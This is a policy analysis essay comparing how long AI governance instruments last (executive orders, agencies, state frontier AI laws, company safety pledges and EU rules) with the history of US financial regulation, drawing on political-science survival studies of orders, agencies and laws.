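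By late September 2008, none of the five banks was still in the programme as an independent investment bank. Bear Stearns had been close to bankruptcy when JPMorgan agreed to buy it in March. Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and the other two had become bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme on 26 September. He said the crisis had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work", and that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the SEC's authority from the start.

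The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, published a review of the Bear Stearns case the same week and gave a different explanation. SEC staff had noticed the bank's heavy concentration in mortgage securities, high borrowing and weak risk management, but had not made it fix these problems. Bear Stearns still met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements as it collapsed, so the requirements were also too weak.

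Cox's explanation suggests that compulsory supervision would have fixed the problem, while Kotz's suggests that it might not have. The case of Silicon Valley Bank supports Kotz's explanation, since the bank's supervision was compulsory and examiners there also saw trouble without acting on it in time. Still, a supervisor who can't stop a company from leaving has a good reason to avoid confrontation.

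The SEC's programme had numerical standards and government examiners, neither of which is in the September accord on AI.

### Coffee's argument

Coffee's explanation for this pattern, the "Regulatory Sine Curve", starts from Mancur Olson's theory that small, organised groups usually beat large, scattered ones (Coffee 2012, *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*). Few of the millions of investors find it worth organising because each loses only a little from weak regulation, while a bank hires lobbyists because it can lose a great deal from strict regulation.

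The financial industry briefly loses its political advantage after a crisis, when voters are angry and attentive and ambitious politicians find it worthwhile to organise them and pass a law. The industry regains its advantage as public attention fades. Agencies write the rules hesitantly and enforce them weakly, and legislators eventually cut back the law.

Coffee's best example is bankers' pay. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in 2008 and still paid $5.33 billion in bonuses. Section 956 of Dodd-Frank required regulators to restrict pay that encouraged dangerous risks. They drafted rules in 2011 and again in 2016 but adopted neither, so the industry had avoided the restrictions before Trump took office, even though Section 956 was still law.

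Coffee explains why some laws last longer than others. Voters in the 1930s had vivid villains whose conduct the reforms targeted, and the laws of that decade survived largely intact for about half a century. He calls the risk that one bank's failure will bring down others a political orphan, because it is abstract and limiting it means less lending, which few voters want.

His remedy is a permanent watchdog that would comment publicly on proposed rules and whose members would choose their own successors. He suggested appointing someone like Barney Frank, the former congressman who co-wrote the Dodd-Frank Act. Frank was then on the board of Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. Even if no president can replace the watchdog's members, they may still share the industry's outlook.

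### Romano's objection and the AI rules

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, also thinks crises produce financial laws, but she argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that Congress acts before it understands what went wrong and adopts ready-made solutions that fit badly. Because US laws are so hard to repeal, she argues, the mistakes stay and each crisis adds more. She recommends sunset clauses and a required later review, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013).

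This is the strongest objection to Coffee because the statutes mostly support it. After 16 years, the Volcker ban, the consumer bureau and the stricter regime for the largest banks are all still law. Coffee's evidence is strongest on matters below the statute, such as rules, staff and lawsuits. Both accounts can be true if a crisis law is hard to repeal but its enforcement is easy to reduce.

*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* challenges both views. It examines seven major laws from 1913 to 2020 and finds that crises, close elections and a bank merger all set off legislation. The bills changed a great deal before temporary coalitions passed them. The bank failures of 2023 fit this account, since they led to no major banking law.

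If Romano's argument holds for AI, a federal law passed in response to the 2026 incidents would be aimed at those incidents and hard to correct. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, for example, its spending thresholds could remain long after they stopped identifying the riskiest developers, and its limit on state laws could be just as hard to change.

Coffee's argument implies that Commerce officials would weaken an AI safety law through its standards and licences once voters had moved on. The most likely result would resemble the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's situation, in which Congress can't agree to repeal the law and the agency does little under it.

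The decline could be slower in AI than in banking. Safety groups already have funding and staff, so the public interest is better represented than it was before Dodd-Frank. But the July attack harmed another technology company rather than millions of borrowers, so it may not hold voters' attention for long.

Romano's prediction depends on how hard it is to change a federal statute, so it applies much less to the rules governments have adopted since the incidents. The June order and the September accord lack that protection, and state laws are easier to change, as Colorado showed. Coffee thought Europe was better insulated from lobbying, though he acknowledged that it might also retreat, only more slowly. The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules makes such a retreat look more likely.

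## Studies of how long orders, agencies and laws last

The Clean Air Act and the Dodd-Frank Act are well known partly because of how they fared, so they may not be typical. To find out what is typical, political scientists have tracked thousands of executive orders, hundreds of federal agencies and many major laws, recording when each one ended or changed.

Many of these studies use survival analysis, a set of methods for estimating how long things last. It uses the hazard rate, the chance that something that exists at the start of a period ends during it, and accounts for cases that hadn't ended when the data stopped.

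Suppose a researcher follows ten executive orders. Presidents revoke two of them in the first presidential term, so the hazard, or share of the orders followed through that term that are revoked, is 20%. Three of the eight survivors are too recent to have gone through a second term. Of the other five, one is revoked in the second term, so the hazard is again 20%. The estimated chance of lasting two terms is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. A simple count would give 70%, because seven of the ten orders still stand, but it would include the three that haven't faced a second term. Like those three orders, California's SB 53 and the other state frontier laws are too recent to show how long they will last.

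### How often presidents revoke orders

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, applied survival analysis to the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She found that presidents were most likely to revoke orders from predecessors whose politics were far from their own. Orders lasted longer if they rested on a statute, concerned foreign policy, or came from a president in conflict with Congress. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she attributes the durability of orders issued during conflict with Congress to their higher quality and the wider agreement behind them. She also notes preliminary evidence from the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige that longer deliberation among agencies helps an order last.

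Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, rechecked Thrower's data and extended them to 2021, for a total of nearly 6,500 orders. One problem they describe is that President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders with a single order in 1986, which accounted for about 23% of all revocations in the original data, according to their supplement. The White House described the revoked orders as "obsolete or inactive", so revoking them changed very little policy, though it gave Reagan some publicity for his deregulation campaign. A model that treats these revocations as separate decisions gives that one order far too much influence.

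The original data also attributed 65 revocations to the wrong president. Correcting the errors left Thrower's results broadly the same. But some estimates changed direction when Lowande and Poznansky added or removed control variables, which are other influences that the model holds constant. The effect of disagreement between presidents held up best.

They therefore asked the simpler question of whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term, which happened to 11% of orders. The chance rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president came from the other party, and by about 3 points if the signing president's party controlled Congress. So two different methods suggest that orders signed under divided government last longer.

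Over the whole period, 74% of orders were never formally revoked. Most revocations came from a president of the signer's party, and 29% came from the signer. Many revocations were therefore probably routine updates that involved little political conflict.

*Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript that builds on Thrower's study, covers 2,951 orders from 1955 to 2013. Its revoked share is higher, at 32.9%, partly because it counts an order as revoked if a later one effectively replaced it. Presidents substantively amended 11.2% of the orders. The odds of revocation were 86% lower when the president faced a Congress controlled by the other party, and fell as public disapproval of the president rose. The size of these effects is uncertain because the manuscript uses year-by-year data similar to those that gave Lowande and Poznansky unstable results.

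Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in conditions that favour revocation. He came from the other party, he disagreed with Biden about AI, and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. Even so, 448 days was short for an executive order, since most outlast the next presidential term. The data may overstate how long orders last today, because they stop in 2021 and so miss the dozens of Biden's policies that Trump cancelled in January 2025.

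### Orders that commit government assets

Lowande and Poznansky argue that an order is harder to reverse if it releases, moves, alters or sets aside government assets or staff, for example by selling land, declassifying documents or deploying troops. By their count, 41% of orders did this. Presidents later revoked 21% of those orders, compared with 30% of the rest. The difference remained after they controlled for political conditions, but they found only weak evidence that such orders are also better protected against a change of party.

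One case shows how an order can affect events after a president revokes it. In 2015 Obama ordered the recall of tracked armoured vehicles, bayonets and grenade launchers that the federal government had given to local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the police had returned the equipment and the military had scrapped most of it. In Michigan, the National Guard destroyed the armoured vehicles in target practice. The value of the controlled equipment that police held fell slightly over the 18 months after Trump's order.

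The classification is based on what each order told officials to do, not on whether they did it. A computer sorted 63% of the orders by the wording of their titles. Lowande and Poznansky separately coded a sample of 200 and agreed on about 89%, so the categories are at least fairly consistent.

Executive Order 14110 would probably have counted as easy to reverse, because it told agencies to collect reports, write rules and study problems, and committed few assets directly. Most modern orders are similar. The share of orders that commit assets fell from more than half before the early 1950s to about one in five since Reagan.

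This suggests that a testing order could be made more durable by requiring agencies to publish their results. A later president could stop further publication but couldn't make the published findings secret again. Trump's 2026 order relies on a classified benchmark, so the public might be left with almost nothing if a successor revoked the order.

### How long agencies last

Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* found that only 27 of the 421 federal agencies it examined had ended, which gave some support to the common assumption that agencies never die. But Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that Kaufman had looked only at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1960 couldn't appear in the data, so the count understated how often agencies end.

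Lewis used the government's official directory to follow 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives the share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, which is also the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

An agency's risk of being terminated at any given time was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk more than tripled when unified control of the White House and Congress passed from one party to the other. Agencies created by statute had about half the risk of those that a president or a department had set up without Congress.

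Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, re-examined almost the same agencies and estimated their median life at ten years. His model suggests that creating an agency by statute raised its chance of surviving 15 years by 10 to 15 percentage points, and its chance of surviving 50 years by 20 to 30 points. Agencies also tended to last longer if their leaders served fixed terms or had to come from both parties.

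Some of that advantage may come from political support rather than the statute itself, because Congress is more likely to pass a law for an agency with strong supporters, who would defend it anyway. Lewis controlled for each agency's function and size, and for whether government was divided when it began, but he had no direct measure of its outside support. Codifying an existing office, as the bills on the Commerce Department's testing centre would do, could therefore add less durability than his figures imply.

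Lewis also defines the end of an agency fairly strictly, so one that only changes its name or moves whole to another department counts as alive. The AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice and altered its mission, but it has stayed inside NIST, so Lewis would probably count it as one surviving agency. Even when an agency ends, the government usually gives its functions to another one. Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, and created the Surface Transportation Board to take over its remaining work.

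Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians have reason to hesitate before closing an agency, because they can't reverse the decision and building a replacement is expensive. Changing an agency's leaders or mission is cheaper and easier to undo, which may help explain why Trump's officials redirected the AI Safety Institute instead of closing it. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which traces all of Sweden's executive agencies from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganise agencies to remove protections that earlier governments built in.

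### How long laws and programmes last

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied why Congress soon amends some major laws and leaves others unchanged. They argue that Congress is more likely to amend a law that passed when different parties controlled Congress and the White House, or when the House and Senate were far apart politically. They argue the same of complex laws, whose effects are hard to predict, and of laws that passed by divisive votes.

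Divided government therefore seems to have opposite effects on laws and orders. This may be because a president who faces a hostile Congress signs more cautious orders, while a law passed by rival parties contains concessions that each side would like to remove. A Democratic Congress and a Republican president would have to agree on any federal AI law passed in 2027, unless Congress had the votes to override his veto, so this research gives some reason to expect early amendments.

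Outright repeal requires more political change. Jordan Ragusa studied repeals of landmark laws from 1951 to 2006 in *The Lifecycle of Public Policy* (2010). He and Nathaniel Birkhead later studied the period from 1877 to 2012 and found that repeals were most likely when a cohesive party took control after a long time in the minority.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell reached a similar result for federal spending in *After Enactment* (2010). They followed every domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003 and separated those that ended from those Congress only restructured. Programmes were more likely to end or shrink as the party make-up of Congress diverged from that of the Congress that created them.

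Across these studies, a change in the party in power is the most consistent threat to orders, agencies and programmes. The state frontier AI laws haven't yet been through such a change.

### Why some reforms attract defenders

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that some major reforms outlast the coalition that passed them because they create groups that gain from them and lead companies to make investments that would lose value if the old policy returned. Removing the institutions that ran the old policy also helps.

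Congress ended federal control of airline fares and routes in 1978, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had run the old system, closed in 1985. By then airlines had rebuilt their route networks and new companies had entered the market. Few airlines had reason to want the old rules back, and the board that had applied them was gone.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 proved less durable. It removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but Congress gradually added new ones. The congressional committees that had granted the original breaks kept the power to grant more, and the reform's benefits were spread across millions of taxpayers who had little reason to organise.

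The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 passed with large majorities from both parties, but better-off older people had to start paying for it before most of the benefits arrived. They protested, and Congress repealed the main provisions about 17 months after President Reagan signed the act. Those provisions lasted only slightly longer than Biden's AI order.

Lowande and Poznansky distinguish their own effect, which comes from results that cannot be undone, from the political resistance to reversal that Patashnik describes. If a president opens federal waters to drilling, nobody can put the extracted oil back, whatever the politics. Patashnik's explanation is about the resistance from groups such as the companies that paid for the rigs, which will also lobby against a reversal.

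His argument is persuasive, but it rests on a handful of detailed cases. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a reform that lasts for other reasons has more time to attract investment and supporters.

### What the counts leave out

These studies mostly record formal events, so they largely miss non-enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would count as a surviving agency under a surviving law, although it opened only one enforcement case in about 18 months. An executive order that agencies ignore would count among the 74% that no president revoked. The share of orders that still have any effect must be lower, but nobody seems to have measured it.

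A count of amendments can also make a law look less durable than it is. Maltzman and Shipan were interested in whether the original bargain survived, so they counted amendments that strengthened a law as changes, along with those that weakened it. By that measure, Congress changed the Clean Air Act in 1990 when it extended the act to acid rain.

The studies of laws cover only federal ones, which a minority of senators can usually protect from repeal under the Senate's 60-vote rule. Most state legislatures have no equivalent rule. Colorado replaced its AI law 13 days after a state senator introduced the new bill, which would be extraordinarily fast for Congress. Federal survival rates may therefore make state AI laws look more durable than they are.

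No comparable count seems to exist for voluntary pledges. Researchers have measured whether voluntary environmental programmes reduced pollution and how many of their White House commitments AI companies appeared to keep, but those studies provide little evidence of how long pledges last. A survival study would need a list of pledges with the date and wording of each version, but companies can change a web page without announcing it, and some pledges have no clear end. No signatory has formally withdrawn from the 2023 White House commitments, so the study would have to record them as still in effect or choose an arbitrary date on which they stopped mattering.

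## Whether fast adoption costs durability

Agencies that Congress created have tended to outlast those that presidents or departments set up alone. That fits a broader argument about speed:

1. An instrument is quick to adopt when it needs few people's consent.
2. If few people can adopt an instrument, few people can undo it.
3. Quick instruments are therefore less likely to last.

Biden's 2023 AI order fits well with the argument that fast adoption makes measures less durable, since one president signed it and another revoked it. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, which uses cases from the United States, the EU and Canada to examine whether people can challenge decisions influenced by AI. They described this protection as "fast and revocable" when it rested on administrative policy and "durable and slow" when it rested on a statute.

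### Consent, speed and undoing

Quick adoption can also come from wide agreement, as with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Colorado's AI Act needed majorities in both chambers, yet Governor Polis signed it 37 days after its introduction on 10 April 2024. Instruments that need little consent are not always fast. The Commerce Department took 317 days to propose its reporting rule for developers, although the proposal needed no vote.

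Orders, White House memos and company pledges are about as easy to undo as to adopt. An agency, by contrast, can spend years on a rule that Congress then overturns by simple majority. Legislators can also change a statute much faster than they passed it. The EU AI Act and its 2026 amendment needed the same approvals, but the amendment took about a fifth of the time, since moving dates and deleting duties takes less drafting than writing them.

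An instrument that one official could end will survive, as the AI Safety Institute did, if that official wants to keep it. The speed of adoption therefore seems to be a better guide to how easily an instrument could be ended than to whether anyone will try.

### The instruments compared

The table first lists the instruments that had no public proposal, then the rest from fastest to slowest adoption. The last column shows whether a government that opposed the instrument has since had the power to end it.

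| Instrument | Time to adoption | First serious attempt to undo it | What operates in December 2026 | Opponents in power yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | No public proposal | New name and priorities, June 2025 | A renamed centre that tests models privately and publishes little | Yes |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Private talks | Companies' own revisions, from April 2025 | Published frameworks, some with weaker promises | No, only companies can withdraw |
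| AI Diffusion rule, January 2025 | No public proposal | Commerce's decision to rescind, May 2025 | Nothing | Yes |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Private talks | None | Plans, with first deadlines on 31 December | No |
| Colorado AI Act, May 2024 | 37 days | Postponement, August 2025 | Nothing; a lighter law starts in January 2027 | No |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Under 2 months | None | An unpublished voluntary framework | No |
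| White House commitments, July 2023 | About 11 weeks | None | Some of the promised practices | No, only companies can withdraw |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 101 days | Revocation, January 2025 | Nothing directly | Yes |
| White House memo on federal AI use, March 2024 | About 5 months | Replacement, April 2025 | A successor memo with fewer safeguards | Yes |
| SB 53, California, September 2025 | 265 days | House draft to override it, June 2026 | All its main duties | No |
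| RAISE Act, New York, December 2025 | About 9 months, or nearly 13 to the amended text | House draft to override it, June 2026 | Nothing until January 2027 | No |
| SB 315, Illinois, July 2026 | At most about 18 months | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Nothing until January 2027 | No |
| EU rules on general-purpose models, June 2024 | About 38 months | Companies' request for a pause, July 2025 | All duties, with fines possible since August | No |
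| EU high-risk rules, June 2024 | About 38 months | Companies' request for a pause, July 2025 | Nothing until December 2027 | No |

Adoption time runs from the first public text or formal step to signature or publication, though some starting points are rough. The count for the 2023 order starts on 21 July 2023, when the White House promised further executive action alongside the company pledges, as Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) reported, but officials may have begun drafting earlier. The count for the 2026 order starts with Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, and the count for the 2023 pledges starts with Vice President Harris's meeting with company heads.

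The two sets of EU rules have the same start date, the Commission's proposal of April 2021. That date overstates how long the rules for general-purpose models took to adopt, because legislators added the separate chapter on such models during the negotiations.

An attempt to undo an instrument counts as serious if it was a formal step or an organised public request to end, delay or cut that particular instrument. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws doesn't count because it named neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act. The last column is "no" for the state laws because their federal opponents have never had the votes in Congress to override them.

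The table leaves out measures that were never adopted, such as California's SB 1047 and Commerce's reporting rule. This makes slow instruments look better than they are, because the table omits bills that fail after years of work.

### What fits the argument and what doesn't

All four instruments with a "yes" came from Biden's executive branch, and Congress voted on none of them. The Trump administration ended the 2023 order and the Diffusion rule but kept altered versions of the institute and the memo. All four were adopted fairly quickly, so speed can't explain why two survived. No AI statute has faced the same test, so nobody can compare how well quick and slow instruments hold up under it.

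An executive instrument can lose some parts and keep others. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, the memo's 2025 version kept agencies' inventories of their AI systems, along with appeals and human oversight, but dropped the requirements to notify people and let them opt out. The inventories were unusually well protected, though, because Trump had started them himself and Congress wrote them into law in 2022.

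NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from January 2023, also survived. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the framework's status never depended on Biden's order, which came later. Trump's AI Action Plan called for revising the framework rather than withdrawing it.

Counting only formal withdrawals makes the company pledges look more durable than they are, because a company can rewrite its safety framework without withdrawing its promise to have one. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but still publishes a framework, so it formally keeps the Seoul commitment even though it has changed much of what the commitment was for.

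The EU's high-risk rules are the clearest case against the idea that faster adoption makes rules less durable. Legislators adopted them slowly, yet postponed them before they took effect. Colorado's AI Act fits the idea fairly well, since legislators passed it in a few weeks and passed its replacement even faster.

The Colorado senator who sponsored the original law also sponsored its replacement, and the European Commission had the same president when it proposed the EU rules as when it proposed delaying them, so neither setback came from a hostile successor.

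### Other explanations

How long a law lasts may depend on breadth of support instead of speed of adoption. Sarbanes-Oxley and the Clean Air Act both passed almost unanimously and both lasted. Colorado's replacement law passed with far more votes than the original. But the European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and the dates for its high-risk rules still changed.

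Light requirements may also help a law last, and those in the state laws on frontier AI are light. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* notes that only a few companies and models may currently meet the laws' thresholds. But Biden's executive order required developers only to submit reports, and Trump still revoked it.

Instruments may last longer once their duties have begun. The Commission left the EU's general-purpose rules, which were already in force, in place when it chose which rules to delay. Colorado's act, the EU's high-risk rules and the Diffusion rule were all dropped or delayed before most companies had to comply. The White House memo is an exception, since agencies were already carrying it out when the Trump administration replaced it.

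Some instruments last because someone gains from keeping them. OpenAI has endorsed the template shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Under OpenAI's approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", Congress would write the state laws into federal statute and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI therefore wants to keep the rules but not the state statutes that contain them, and it could help to end all three laws.

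The state laws may also have survived only because they are young. Suppose each was fairly fragile, with a 20% chance of repeal every year. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been law for about 14 months, the RAISE Act for almost 12 and the Illinois act for five, or about 2.6 years in total. The chance of no repeal would be 0.8 to the power of 2.6, or about 56%, so all three laws would more likely than not have survived this long even if they were fragile.

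### Why fourteen cases can't settle it

An instrument's durability could depend on its breadth of support, how light it is, whether its duties had begun, who gains from it, and its age. Even if each of these five factors had only two values, such as light or heavy, there would be 32 possible combinations, and fourteen instruments can cover at most 14 of them. Isolating the effect of one factor requires cases that match on the other four, and the table has almost none.

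The explanations are also hard to separate. A law with light duties tends to draw more votes and fewer lawsuits, and companies that already comply may want to keep it. SB 53 has light duties, is recent and is in force, and some of the companies it covers support its approach. Its survival so far fits all of these explanations, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. The EU's two sets of rules are the most closely matched pair, because the same legislature adopted them on the same date, but they differ in most other ways.

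Trump's return to office caused the changes in all four tested cases, so they are closer to one test than to four separate tests. President Reagan's mass revocation in 1986 created the same problem for researchers studying executive orders.

Rost had this problem with the six AI governance arrangements he studied. Those overseeing the most capable systems did worst, but they also had the weakest designs, and he couldn't tell which explained the result. He presents his patterns as hypotheses, and the same caution seems right here. The data are consistent with a trade-off between speed and durability, but also with speed having no effect after accounting for who opposed an instrument and how much it demanded of them.

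### What quick instruments do in the meantime

An instrument that is adopted quickly can operate while a statute is still under negotiation. The first White House pledges came in July 2023, and SB 53's duties began 895 days later. In between, no US statute required frontier developers to publish a safety plan, and the government relied on voluntary testing agreements and Commerce's pilot survey to learn about new models.

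The statute may also never pass. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, about two and a half years after the government introduced it. Canadians still rely on a 2019 Treasury Board directive to challenge automated government decisions, and the executive can amend that directive without Parliament.

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit in February 2025, the policy writer Peter Wildeford called pledges "a crucial stage in a well-established process". He argued that airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and that regulators later built formal rules on them. Trying a practice voluntarily gives legislators evidence that a rule requiring it would work. It can also matter in court, because judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. Arnold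 & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) makes the same point about the September accord and adds that it could affect companies that never signed.

Wildeford doubts there is enough time for the whole process of turning custom into law for AI. He notes that aviation had decades to do this, and that its regulators could learn from accidents that were tragic but local.

### The compute threshold

The figure of 10^26 operations is the clearest example of a quickly adopted instrument having a lasting effect. Biden's order used it only as a stopgap until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, which it never finished. But Scott Wiener used the same figure in SB 1047, which he introduced 100 days after the order.

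The compute threshold in Biden's order outlived both the bill and the order. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the California, New York and Illinois laws all use it to define a frontier model. It also appeared in a Utah bill that died after a White House letter, and it is in the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced together. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Biden's order inspired the thresholds in US bills. Without the order, legislators might still have settled on some compute figure, as the EU did at 10^25, but they probably wouldn't all have picked the same one.

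The compute threshold now has firmer legal standing than the order that introduced it, but state legislators have made a stopgap hard to change. In comments to California's expert group, the Institute for Law and AI warned that a compute threshold could cover harmless models, miss dangerous ones, or both. For instance, better algorithms could let a developer build a dangerous model with less computing power. The institute also predicted that California would leave out a way to update the threshold unless the idea had determined champions. SB 53 does include an update mechanism, but it is weak.

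### The published safety framework

Anthropic was the first company to adopt a safety framework. The Seoul commitments spread the idea to other companies, SB 53 made it a legal duty for large developers, and New York and Illinois copied that duty.

The idea has also spread beyond the people who started it. The Utah Legislature's Republican-sponsored *AI Transparency Act* would have required "public safety and child protection plans". The FRONTIER Act would make large developers write, publish and comply with a framework, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, included a "safety and security framework" in his own model statute, a term also used in the EU's code of practice.

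Only part of the promise became law, however. Three states required companies to publish a plan, which was also the easier duty for companies to accept. None of the three required them to hold back models they couldn't make safe enough, which companies had also promised at Seoul. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act contained a similar ban, but neither governor accepted it.

### Do quick wins delay statutes?

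The value of a quick instrument depends partly on how it changes the chance of passing a statute. An order that lasts 448 days, as Biden's did, provides about 12% as many days of protection as a statute with the same content that lasts ten years. Signing the order would therefore reduce the expected days of protection if it lowered the statute's chance of passing by more than about 12 percentage points, and increase them if it lowered the chance by less or raised it. Nobody has measured this effect, but some people have argued that quick instruments make a statute more likely and others that they make it less likely.

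Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argues that the 2023 pledges were significant in a setting where politics often blocks legislation, though it accepts that the companies had financial reasons to present themselves well. On this view, the pledges risked little because Congress wasn't about to act.

Axios' *Capitol Hill eyes AI commitments skeptically* (2023) gave the opposite view three days after the pledges. It reported that Congress had learned from social media that "promises of self-regulation lead to bills dying", citing earlier efforts on political advertising, online privacy and content moderation. Lawmakers would propose a bill, companies would offer a new promise, and the bill would stall. For example, Senator Amy Klobuchar's bill on disclosing online political ads had still not passed when platforms adopted their own transparency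 measures.

The commentary *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* described the same effect as a possible benefit, suggesting that pledges kept in good faith "could ease the pressure to assert top-down control".

Advocates also have limited time to divide between voluntary commitments and legislation. After the Seoul summit, the Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* argued that campaigning for company frameworks had brought diminishing returns since the 2023 pledges and didn't deserve most of the safety movement's political energy. The group wanted binding law and co-sponsored SB 1047 through its advocacy arm.

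The evidence since 2023 is mixed. In July 2023 Senate leader Chuck Schumer promised a comprehensive AI framework within months, and Congress still hasn't passed one. But Congress hasn't passed a general privacy law either, so the voluntary pledges may have had little to do with it. None of the senators Axios quoted treated the pledges as a reason to wait.

People have used a softer measure as an argument against a harder one at least twice. Newsom cited the AI Safety Institute's forthcoming guidance when he vetoed SB 1047, and David Sacks reportedly cited companies' existing cooperation when he objected to Trump's draft order in May 2026. Newsom had other objections to the bill, and Trump soon signed a similar order, so neither case proves that the softer measure changed the outcome.

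There is much better evidence that legislators reuse the content of pledges than that pledges delay legislation, because anyone can compare the texts. But both could have happened. The 2023 pledges could have slowed Congress while giving state legislators something to copy, which is roughly what one would expect if pledges relieve pressure mainly on the government that announces them.

Gaikwad and colleagues have proposed a way to test whether published AI plans delay enforceable rights. They interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and read 49 policy documents from 19 states. They warn that a legislature that sees inventories and a published plan "may treat AI as governed" before anyone has an enforceable right. They don't claim that this has happened, but they predict that if the effect is real, officials will cite North Carolina's plan, which schedules its next steps between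 December 2026 and June 2027, as a reason to wait. The same test would work in Congress next year, by counting the members who cite the September accord to explain why they oppose the FRONTIER Act.
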